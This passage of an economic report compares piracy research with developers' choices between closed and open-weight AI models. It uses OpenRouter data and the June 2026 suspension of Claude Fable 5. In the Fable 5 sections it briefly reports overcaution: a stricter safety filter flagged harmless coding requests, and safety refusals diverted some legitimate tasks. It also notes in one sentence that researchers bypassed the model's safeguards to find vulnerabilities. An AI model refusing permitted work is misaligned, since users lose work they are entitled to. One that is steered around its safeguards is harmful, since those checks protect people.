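What the channels showed partly explains this result. The researchers built a system that recommended films to each household based on its past viewing, then checked how many of those films were available on the free channels. They estimated that a household whose tastes the channels matched perfectly would be 18% less likely to use BitTorrent during the experiment and would upload 45% less.

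The gap between those two figures matters because BitTorrent users upload as they download, so a 45% fall in uploads probably means that many households pirated less without stopping. The headline result measures only whether a household used BitTorrent at all, just as the Canadian study of cannabis shops measured whether people had used a dealer at all. But most households would have kept pirating to some extent even with a perfect, free catalogue.

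Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. Each way of watching a title has a cost:

- *p* is the price of buying or renting it
- *m* is the disappointment of settling for whatever the subscription service has
- *c* is the cost of pirating it, including inconvenience, poor quality, guilt and legal risk

A household that already knows how to pirate and has a free subscription picks whichever option is less trouble per title. It streams only if the trouble of streaming a title, *m*, is less than the trouble of pirating it, *c*. Making the subscription free doesn't reduce *m*, but a company can reduce it with a better catalogue, and enforcement can raise *c*.

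A better catalogue is expensive. The researchers estimated that a catalogue of 5,600 titles, the size of Netflix's American catalogue at the time, would match only half of what these households wanted. The households would have paid at most $3.25 a month for it, well below market prices. Film studios also kept new releases off subscription services so that they could sell them in other ways first.

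The film industry's American trade association helped fund the researchers' centre, and it benefits from the conclusion that legal services need help from enforcement. The random assignment makes the main result hard to dismiss on those grounds. A more serious limit is that the experiment included only people who had already used BitTorrent. It can't show how many others would have started pirating without a legal service, which is the effect NBC's removal revealed.

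The range of requests an AI service will answer is its closest equivalent to a streaming catalogue, so a free account offers little to someone whose main request the service refuses.

### Spotify, piracy and music sales

Music streaming offers a more favourable case. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, studied whether Spotify reduced piracy, legal sales or both. They added up weekly sales and BitTorrent piracy for each of 21 countries in 2012 and 2013, and compared the totals with an index of Spotify use. Comparing individual songs would have been misleading, because people stream, buy and pirate hits more than obscure songs, which makes the three activities look as if they encourage one another.

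One study found that Spotify displaced both piracy and legal downloads. Every 137 streams replaced about one track sale. At $0.007 a stream, those streams brought in $0.96, slightly more than the $0.82 from a sale, so Spotify had little effect on the industry's total revenue.

The lost sales also make displacement harder to calculate. Someone who streams tracks instead of buying them has moved from one legal product to another, so the number of streams overstates the growth in legal use. Usage of a new AI service would likewise overstate the growth in sanctioned use if most of its customers came from other closed services.

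Country totals avoid the problem with hit songs, but faster broadband, new phones and rival services spread during the same years, and some of these changes could have affected piracy. The later version of the research, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?*, used the growth of streaming from 2013 to 2015 and could not separate the effects of different services.

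### European piracy today

The longer trend fits the idea that streaming displaced music piracy. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, Djail and Wajsman, 2024), an EUIPO report, found that Europeans pirated about a quarter as much music in 2023 as at the start of 2017. Its figures come from a company that tracks visits to pirate websites.

| Type of content | Visits per internet user per month, 2023 | Recent trend |
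|---|---|---|
| Television | 5.1 | Roughly flat |
| Publications, largely manga | 2.7 | Flat |
| Films | 0.9 | Down about 25% in a year |
| Software | 0.9 | Up about 6% in a year |
| Music | 0.6 | Slightly up in a year, but far below 2017 |
| All types | 10.2 | Flat since the end of 2021 |

*Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026), a presentation of the EUIPO's latest data, reports a still lower total for 2024 of 9.2 visits per internet user per month, down about 10%.

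Some of that decline may reflect a change in how people pirate. The figures leave out illegal IPTV, in which customers pay a pirate company for a package of channels delivered over the internet. The EUIPO can count visits to the sites where people sign up, but not how much they watch. About 2.1% of internet users visited such a site in an average month of 2023, nearly 10% more than in 2022. In a cautious simulation, Bornas Cayuela and colleagues estimated that 1% of internet users could have subscribed over those two years. If that many people had moved from pirate websites to IPTV, each would have had to make 100 fewer visits a month to those websites to explain the whole decline in 2024. With more subscribers, the reduction needed per person would be smaller.

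Legal services have done better against music piracy than video piracy, and catalogues may help explain why. The big music services offer nearly the same songs, so one account satisfies most listeners, while video services compete by keeping popular shows to themselves. Paid subscriptions alone can't explain the difference, because more EU internet users paid for film, series or sports streaming (32.7%) than for music (23.0%) in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *Streaming surged to Europe's top pick as music and news lag* (2026). But listeners can also use legal music services free with advertisements. The comparison is rough because someone can play a pirated song for years after one visit to a site, while a television series may take dozens of visits.

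Legal music services have also become a source of pirated music. Nearly half of music piracy in 2023 was "ripping", which usually means saving a permanent copy of a song from a site such as YouTube. This leakage gets easier as more music becomes available to stream.

### Did split catalogues and higher prices bring piracy back?

According to a popular account, Netflix once offered most of what people wanted at a low price, and viewers returned to piracy when studios launched rival services and raised prices. This account is consistent with the experiment with free channels, since splitting a catalogue across services makes each one a worse match for a household's tastes.

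The timing partly supports this account. EUIPO's *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2023) found that piracy fell between 2017 and 2020 and then began to rise. Most of the fragmentation happened after that fall. TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy (Updated)* notes that neither Disney+ nor HBO Max had reached Europe in early 2020, and reports that the police agency Europol considers fragmentation a cause of piracy.

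But the increase came mainly from television and publications, and competition among video services can't explain why more people pirated manga. The pandemic also began in 2020, and it is associated with an increase in television piracy in the EUIPO's statistical model. According to the 2024 edition of the EUIPO's research, the growth in total piracy came before the end of 2021, when HBO Max had only just begun to launch in Europe.

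Later figures are harder to reconcile with a mass return to piracy. Film piracy fell by a quarter in 2023 and total piracy fell in 2024, even though catalogues stayed split and subscriptions became more expensive. Prices were still rising in September 2026, according to Techdirt's *Streaming TV Prices Rising Faster Than Cable Ever Did* (2026), but the European figures end too early to show any effect of the latest increases.

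Piracy might still have been lower without higher prices and split catalogues. Bornas Cayuela and colleagues compared European countries and found less television piracy where more channels were available, and less film piracy where more people knew about legal services. These correlations suggest that legal supply affects piracy, but countries with more channels may differ in other ways.

Live sport is the most plausible case of viewers refusing to pay for another service. Visits to pirate sports sites rose from 0.41 per internet user per month at the end of 2021 to a peak of 0.75 in October 2022, then fell to 0.56 by the end of 2023. Unusually, sports piracy was higher in richer countries. Bornas Cayuela and colleagues suggest that viewers there may already pay for several subscriptions and be reluctant to add another, or that matches may cost more there.

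### Blocking pirate sites

Enforcement can make legal services more attractive by making piracy less convenient. In 2012, when American authorities shut down Megaupload, a popular file-sharing site, studios' revenue from digital films rose by an estimated 6–10%. Godinho de Matos and colleagues reviewed research on several countries and concluded that such measures generally reduce piracy and sometimes increase legal use in the short term.

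The effect of blocking pirate sites depends heavily on how many are blocked. Danaher, Smith and colleagues studied court-ordered blocking in Britain. After internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites and did not increase their use of legal ones. After providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7–12% more.

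Blocking hinders film piracy more than it would hinder local use of AI models. People who pirate films want something new every week and have to get around the block each time, while people who run models locally would face a block only when they wanted a new model.

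## Developers choosing between closed and open-weight models

In the older cases, researchers could count the legal supply but had to estimate the rest. For AI, the marketplace OpenRouter sells both closed and open-weight models and records how much customers use each. In mid-2025 its customers, largely software developers, mostly chose closed models although open ones cost far less. By July 2026 the leading American labs' closed models accounted for less than a quarter of the tokens used, but customers were using almost three times as many tokens from those models as in January. Other models, most of them open-weight, had taken most of a fast-growing market, but this doesn't mean they had taken the closed labs' customers.

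### Closed models in the summer of 2025

OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of models, run by dozens of companies, through one connection. Developers choose a model for each request, so they can easily try a different one. OpenRouter charges the price set by each model's host, plus a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. If price decides which model people use, it should do so on OpenRouter.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily figures for every model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, even though they cost more than open ones. They cost about six times as much based on the average of the weekly figures, and about eight times as much based on the averages for the whole summer ($1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens).

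The gap in performance was much smaller. Weighted by use, open models scored 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions, 83% as high on a coding test and 97% as high in a ranking based on users' preferences. The average time open models took to match the best closed model on the science test also fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

Some popular closed models were both worse and more expensive than an open alternative. Qwen 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 received far more use. Comparing models with similar prices and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open ones got 63% to 88% less use. They also simulated moving all traffic from closed models to open ones wherever the open ones were better and cheaper, which cut total spending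 by about 70%. Applied to the whole market, the saving would be $24.8 billion a year. The estimate assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical and that only price and test scores matter, so it is better read as a rough measure of how much buyers valued everything else they wanted.

Two other studies of OpenRouter both found that closed models led in 2025, but by different margins. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's own records of more than 100 trillion tokens, which give the model, time and size of each request but not its text. From November 2024 to November 2025, closed models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens, Chinese open models 13.0% and other open models 13.7%. The share of Chinese open models started as low as 1.2% and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Employees of OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz wrote the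 study.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used figures from OpenRouter's public pages and found larger swings. The open share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The August figure is well above the 15% to 30% that Nagle and Yue found over the summer, and it conflicts with the paper's own statement that the open share stayed below 30%. Differences of a few percentage points between studies of this marketplace therefore mean little, but the change in 2026 was much larger.

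### What buyers were paying for

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why buyers stayed with closed models but could not test any of them. Several would be good reasons to pay more. Standard tests may miss qualities that matter in a finished product, such as reliability. A company that has tuned its software to one model has to redo that work to switch to another. It may also want an established supplier it can hold responsible when something goes wrong. Other reasons rest on mistakes. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that some companies fear an open model will make their private data public, although they can run one entirely on their own servers.

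In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), the economist Marco Taboga argues that customers buy a service and that the weights are only one part of it. The other parts Taboga lists include a search index, a contract, enough chips to answer everyone quickly, and the software that turns a model into a coding assistant. Banks and hospitals need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts liability. Downloading the weights provides neither. Capacity also matters. Within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all.

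This is convincing for a company that buys a subscription, but less so for OpenRouter's customers, who buy plain access to a model and bring their own software. They still paid the premium, probably in large part for better code. In one week of September 2025, the leading companies earned $4.2 million from closed models through OpenRouter. Of that, $2.7 million went to Anthropic, whose models programmers had widely preferred until xAI released a cheap rival in late August. DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer, took in $76,000.

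Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used the most capable models on average, while people doing translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. Few customers bought the best available model for any purpose. The overall sixfold premium therefore combines customers who paid a lot for quality with others who paid hardly anything extra.

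Nagle and Yue calculated that if open models vanished and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%. Because open models brought in about 4% of revenue, their users would have paid roughly a quarter to four-fifths more, not six times as much. The closed models that competed most closely with open ones were small and cheap, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

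### How a share can collapse while use triples

Aubakirova and colleagues thought that the open share had settled at roughly 30%, but within months it was far higher. The table uses Taboga's estimates of weekly use on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens. The four labs are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The figures for all other models are the total minus use of these labs' closed models.

| Week beginning | Four US labs' closed models | All other models | Four labs' share |
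|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, use of the four labs' closed models grew 2.9-fold, while use of all other models grew almost 16-fold. Total use grew almost eightfold, adding about 50 trillion tokens a week, and only 17% of the increase went to the four labs. With growth divided this way, the four labs would lose most of their market share even if no customer left them.

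The other 77% includes closed models from other companies, so it is not all open-weight use. It also includes open models that the four labs published themselves. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz counted only tokens from models that could be identified as open or closed, and put the open-weight share at 69.1%.

Whether open models displaced closed ones depends on how much the four labs would have sold without open competition. If use of their models would have grown 2.9-fold anyway, open models displaced none of it. If the labs would have kept 62% of the July total, they lost more than 22 trillion tokens a week. That second estimate is surely too high, since developers would not have bought so many tokens at closed-model prices. It is even harder to tell from these figures whether closed models displaced open ones. Closed models also improved during those months, and open-weight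 use might have grown even faster if they had not.

Token counts also exaggerate how much work moved from closed to open-weight models. Customers increasingly run agents, which call a model repeatedly to complete a task and use far more tokens than a conversation does. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that requests in which a model uses an outside tool went from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Some models also use more tokens than others for the same work. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests for which the median model needed 63 million. If a developer replaces a closed model with an open-weight one that writes twice as much, open-weight tokens rise by twice as much as closed tokens fall.

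The four labs' position was stronger when measured by spending. An OpenRouter analyst told Quartz (2026) that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones. If that discount applied to all the other models in the table, the four labs would have received between 42% and 75% of spending in July.

### Price, quality or fear of losing access

Customers who switch to open models usually cite price. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. But price alone can't explain why buyers moved in 2026, because open models were already almost 90% cheaper in 2025, when closed ones had most of the market, and the gap did not widen.

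The same percentage difference in price matters more to a customer with a larger bill, because the cost of switching is largely fixed. Suppose that moving to an open model takes $50,000 of engineering work and cuts the bill by 90%. A company that spends $1,000 a month would need more than four and a half years to recover the cost, while one that spends $100,000 a month would need less than three weeks. Agents have pushed many companies' bills from the lower figure towards the higher one. Borri and colleagues describe firms struggling with soaring token budgets and sending more of their agents' requests to cheaper models.

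Open-weight models have also moved closer to closed models in quality. By the middle of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about five points behind the best closed model on a common index, and Kimi K3 then entered the same index in third place. On some tasks the gap has disappeared. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested how well models write rules for detecting cyberattacks. When the models could take as many steps as they needed, GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. Under the test's usual limit of 70 messages, the scores of the leading open and closed models were too close to tell apart.

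Open models were already cheaper, and better quality probably let developers take advantage of the lower price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had already found that open models gave the best results on science questions at low and medium cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates of all. As open models improve, the cheaper model is good enough for more tasks.

Closed models can also be cheap, though. In July 2026, running one standard set of tests cost $640 with xAI's closed Grok 4.5 and $712 with the open GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, another open model, cost $2,437, only 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The four labs lost share even though one of them sold a closed model about as cheap as a leading open one, so developers must have cared about more than cost.

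American companies' shift to Chinese models began four months before the US government order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June, so fear of losing access cannot have started it. According to Quartz, American companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. The average over the previous twelve months was 11%.

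It could still have added to the shift later. Borri and colleagues put OpenRouter's total at about 100 trillion tokens a month in May, or 23 trillion a week. The total reached 58 trillion in the week of 20 July, so more than two-thirds of the year's growth came after May. However, Kimi K3 was released on 16 July, so Taboga's last figure may partly reflect people trying it out.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

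Whether making closed models cheaper would draw many users away from open ones depends on how sensitive users are to price. Economists measure this sensitivity as an elasticity, the percentage change in use associated with a 1% change in price. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison misses much of the effect of price because expensive models are usually better, and people use them for that reason.

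Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. Quality is nearly constant across these hosts, so the effect of price is easier to isolate. A host that cut its price by 10% processed about 11% more tokens, an elasticity of −1.11. Some of that increase may not reflect customers' choices, since OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

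This response is weak, given that the hosts sell almost the same product. Customers seem to value a host's speed and reliability, or they don't follow prices closely. Closed and open models differ much more than two hosts of one model do, so a small price cut by a closed service would probably win over fewer users. But the estimate comes from day-to-day changes, and a company may need months to test a new model and move its work. The estimate covers only open models, so it does not measure how many of their users a cheaper closed model would attract.

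The launch of Grok Code Fast 1 offers a partial test of whether sanctioned access draws developers away from open-weight models. xAI released this closed coding model in late August 2025. It was fast and cheap, and for a time it was free in Roo Code, a popular coding program. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic. Demirer and colleagues partly attribute the fall in open-weight models' share, from 45% to 25% by December, to Grok. But use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend after the launch, and they concluded that Grok had expanded the market. Cheap sanctioned access therefore raised channelisation, the share of use going through sanctioned services, with little visible displacement of other models. Similarly, open models later reduced the closed labs' share while use of closed models kept growing.

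Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, by contrast, each took most of their early use from the previous Claude model and hardly affected use of other companies' models. For 3.7, the number of tokens gained almost equaled the number the previous model lost. Improving a closed service may mostly move its existing customers to the new version. None of these launches was a controlled experiment, so other events in the same weeks could have masked a small loss of open-weight use.

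### Firms, scientists and the users who stay

Companies outside OpenRouter switch less readily. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which serves more established firms. In mid-2025, just over half of these firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. The average OpenRouter account uses more than five models, according to Borri and colleagues. Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time, which limited its customers' choices, but it processed about as many tokens in three months of 2025 as OpenRouter did in the whole year.

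Some firms outside OpenRouter have adopted Chinese models quickly. Quartz reports that GLM-5.2 spread faster than any other model tracked in 2026 by Vercel, a company that runs websites and AI applications for developers. But Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July.

Scientists have also moved towards open models, but unevenly. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million research articles for language models used in the research itself, excluding help with writing. Papers that used a single model family give the clearest evidence of choice, since papers that compare many will include both open and closed models. OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% of single-family papers in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44%, and half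 of that was Alibaba's Qwen.

Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% to 8.6% between 2025 and 2026. This suggests that scientists weren't choosing open models to inspect them or make their results repeatable, since Western open models should then have gained as well. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that 37% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Counting all open models, the figures were about 52% and 28%. Some of this difference may reflect access, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve China and so can't win users there by lowering their prices.

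Once people have built something on a model, some keep using it for a long time. A company that has tested its product with one version has reason not to switch. Aubakirova and colleagues found that certain early groups of users stayed with a model far longer than people who joined later, apparently because it was the first to suit their needs. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that older versions of Qwen and DeepSeek stayed in use after better ones came out, based on requests to hosted open-weight models in late 2025.

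None of the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. New projects go to new models while many old projects stay where they are, and both can be true in a market growing this fast. The difficulty of switching helped closed models in 2025 and now also protects open ones, so a closed service that cuts its prices may attract developers' new projects more easily than it wins back existing ones.

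### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's AI use. Nagle and Yue estimated its share at about 1% in 2025, and Borri and colleagues estimated it at about 2% in 2026. Google reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026. The total use of other models in Taboga's July figures would equal about 6% of Google's monthly figure.

Its customers are also unusual, in that they tend to be developers at young companies who chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching. Large companies often sign contracts directly with a closed lab, and the data exclude that usage, along with people who use ChatGPT or Claude through an app. Both omissions make open models look more popular than they are. The data also exclude customers who buy directly from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes open models look less popular, but the four labs' share of the whole market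 is probably far above 23%.

OpenRouter records only hosted models, whose operators can still see and refuse requests. This is the more serious gap for a policy about unmonitored use. Banning a customer from a hosted open-weight model achieves less than banning one from a closed service, because the customer can switch to another host. Li and colleagues found 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3.1 on a single Chinese marketplace.

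Nagle and Yue consider it nearly impossible to measure all open-weight use, because people can run the models themselves. There are only partial counts, such as the thousands of servers that Reuters reported on in January 2026. Dunivin's count of scientific papers includes models that researchers ran on their own machines, but it does not separate these from hosted models, and it measures papers rather than tokens. Neither count shows whether local use is growing faster or slower than hosted use.

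Without such a measure, OpenRouter's figures could even suggest that uncontrolled use is falling when it is rising. If a company switched from a hosted open-weight model to running the same model on its own servers, OpenRouter would record a fall in open-weight use, even though providers could no longer see the company's requests.

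## When access was cut off: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Italy in 2023, and China

It is hard to tell why people switch models when prices and quality change gradually. A sudden loss of access is easier to interpret because users neither choose nor expect it. In June 2026, a US government order made Anthropic withdraw its most capable public model for nearly three weeks. The users researchers could track mostly moved to Anthropic's next-best model, and there is little sign that the withdrawal itself led many people to switch to open-weight models. Many Italians looked for ways around a four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023, and people in China still buy Claude from resellers although Anthropic does not serve the country.

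### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from both models, which led it to switch them off for everyone. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees but did not affect its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

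*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute that evening. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, and the error message included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the withdrawal removed a monitored way to do something that people could also do with an open-weight model.

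The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter safety filter. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to pay extra. The company later extended the deadline to 19 July (Willison, 2026).

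### Where Fable's users went

The best evidence on individual users comes from Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, which used the suspension to test whether a better model makes programmers more productive. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, programmers propose each change to a project as a "pull request". Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to the pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua found 297 developers who had opened at least one public pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared their work before, during and after the suspension.

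While Fable 5 was available, it appeared in 82.3% of these developers' Claude-labelled pull requests. During the suspension, it appeared in 0.9%, while Opus 4.8 appeared in 74.6%. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, it appeared in only 26.9%.

Opus 4.8 seems to have been good enough for most of these developers' work. It scored 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test, but access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −1.4 to 4.3), compared with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and not Fable 5. The Fable 5 users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, slightly more than the 4.8 before the release.

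Acceptance is a crude measure of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had accepted 95% of their own, and projects were already accepting more than 90% of what the group proposed. Still, the figures indicate that the developers could finish their usual work without Fable 5, so they would have little reason to look for an open-weight model.

### People the labels can't follow

Hua's percentages cover only pull requests with a Claude label, so they don't count developers who switched to an OpenAI model or ran an open-weight one at home. Of the 253 developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, 84 opened at least one with a Claude label. The other 169 may have left Claude, used it without the label or written the code themselves.

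A mass departure looks unlikely, though. Claude labels appeared on 6.7% of the group's pull requests before Fable 5 came out, 16.5% in its first days, and 6.7% again during the suspension. The developers seem to have returned to their old habits after some initial enthusiasm. Nobody can tell which tool, if any, helped with the remaining 93% of pull requests during the suspension, so a modest move to other companies' models could easily have gone unnoticed.

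The fall from 82.3% to 26.9% also exaggerates how far people gave up on Fable 5, because Hua picked developers who had tried it immediately, when it was a novelty. Vercel runs a gateway to many models, much like OpenRouter, and its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports only 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 to Opus 4.8 in those first days.

One developer distorts the later figure too. After Fable 5 returned, about a third of the group's Claude-labelled pull requests named no model, and 82% of those came from that developer, who used a custom label. Without the pull requests in which that developer named no model, Fable 5's share would have been about 37%.

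### A Chinese launch in the same week

Open-weight use rose while Fable 5 was unavailable. *Quantitative Analysis*, published in early July 2026, grouped OpenRouter's traffic by developer and found that Anthropic's share had fallen from 20.7% to 17.6%, while the share of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models had risen from about zero to 6.7%. It concluded that GLM had taken most of the share Anthropic lost. The table combines some of its weekly figures. The four other Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

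| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | GLM | Four other Chinese developers | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 13.9% |
| 9–15 (release and withdrawal) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 11.6% |
| 16–22 (suspension) | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 12.0% |
| 23–29 (suspension) | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 11.8% |

Many customers may instead have replaced one Chinese model with another, which would fit these numbers better. The four other Chinese developers lost 8.5 percentage points, more than GLM gained, so the combined share of all five fell slightly.

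Anthropic's loss also looks large partly because the comparison starts from Fable 5's launch week. Compared with the week before the launch, its share fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and its token volume rose by about a fifth because OpenRouter itself was growing. GLM also started above zero. The same analysis records about 63 billion tokens a day for the older GLM-5.1 in early June, or nearly 2% of traffic.

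Fable 5 became unavailable on the night of Friday 12 June, and GLM-5.2 came out on Tuesday 16 June. The three days in between help separate the effects of the two events. If losing Fable 5 had sent people straight to open-weight models, GLM-5.1 should have gained users then. Its traffic was below normal on all three days, at 50 billion tokens on the Monday, and jumped only on the day GLM-5.2 came out. The suspension could still have contributed, because some former Fable 5 users may have wanted a better open model than GLM-5.1 or needed a few days to switch.

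GLM-5.2 had plenty of appeal of its own. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it ranked second to Opus 4.8 on three tests of hours-long coding tasks. Vercel put its price at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a useful comparison because it launched on 16 July, after Fable 5's return. By the end of July it ranked eighth among all models on Vercel's gateway, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). GLM-5.2 had ranked eleventh in the last week of June, although it reached seventh on single days. A good open-weight model could evidently become popular just as quickly without a suspension.

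Anthropic's lost customers cannot account for all of GLM's growth. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have processed about 1 trillion more tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 23 June. GLM's weekly use had grown by about 1.8 trillion tokens since the launch week. Even if all of Anthropic's missing tokens had gone to GLM, they would make up a little over half of that increase.

### What businesses paid for

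Some of the spending that Anthropic lost seems to have gone to OpenAI, a closed rival. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Open-weight models stayed below 4%. Anthropic's share had been about as low in April, so the suspension may not explain all of the June drop. Spending also understates any move to open-weight models, because they are cheap.

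The payments company Ramp tracks spending by tens of thousands of American businesses. The share paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Among businesses that bought any AI, 5.8% used platforms offering many models, including open-weight ones, up from 4.5% in January. Of these platform users, 93.2% also paid Anthropic.

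Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the suspension, and then recovered, so some customers evidently kept paying but used Claude less. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

After Fable 5 returned, platform use kept growing by about 0.3 points a month, the same as its average from January to June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that it reached 6.1% of AI-buying businesses in July and 6.4% in August. A lasting shift away from closed models should have produced a faster rise at some point.

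### Why Fable 5 stayed a minority choice

Businesses were still using Fable 5 relatively little a month after its return. It made up 6% of the Anthropic tokens they bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. By comparison, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens.

Price is a simpler explanation for this than damage from the suspension. According to a column by the law firm Steptoe, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about twice as much as Sol. Analysts and investors told Hammond that customers were put off mainly by the price, and that older models could handle most business work. They considered political uncertainty a secondary factor.

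The usage limit probably also mattered for the developers Hua followed. Throughout the period after the return, from 2 to 15 July, subscribers could spend only half of their allowance on Fable 5. Someone who normally used the whole allowance could not have gone back to doing most of their work on the model without paying extra. Anthropic had also released a new mid-priced model, Claude Sonnet 5, the day before Fable 5 returned.

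The safeguards made Fable 5 less attractive too. Even before the suspension, safety refusals sent one in five attempts at a set of difficult computer tasks to Opus 4.8, and the new filter was stricter. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study misuse. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that data retention had held back adoption. Anthropic described the retention rule on 12 June as its own policy, already in force, although Hammond attributes it to the Trump administration.

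On 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which cost less than Fable 5, did better at many tasks and did not require data retention, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports. It soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. The launch came too late to affect Hua's figures, but it gave customers who stayed with Anthropic another reason not to return to Fable 5.

On Vercel's gateway, daily use of Fable 5 returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but nine in ten teams using it in July were new to it. The early users could still all have returned, because few teams had time to try the model in June. If 100 did and all of them came back, 900 newcomers over the whole of July would produce the same proportion. But since total daily use was no higher, the early users must have used it less than they had in June, whether because of the suspension, the new terms or fading novelty.

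### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's cutoff affected the whole ChatGPT service, but only within the country. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority found that OpenAI was collecting and processing personal data illegally. Italians could not use ChatGPT from 31 March until 28 April, when OpenAI met the authority's demands, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024).

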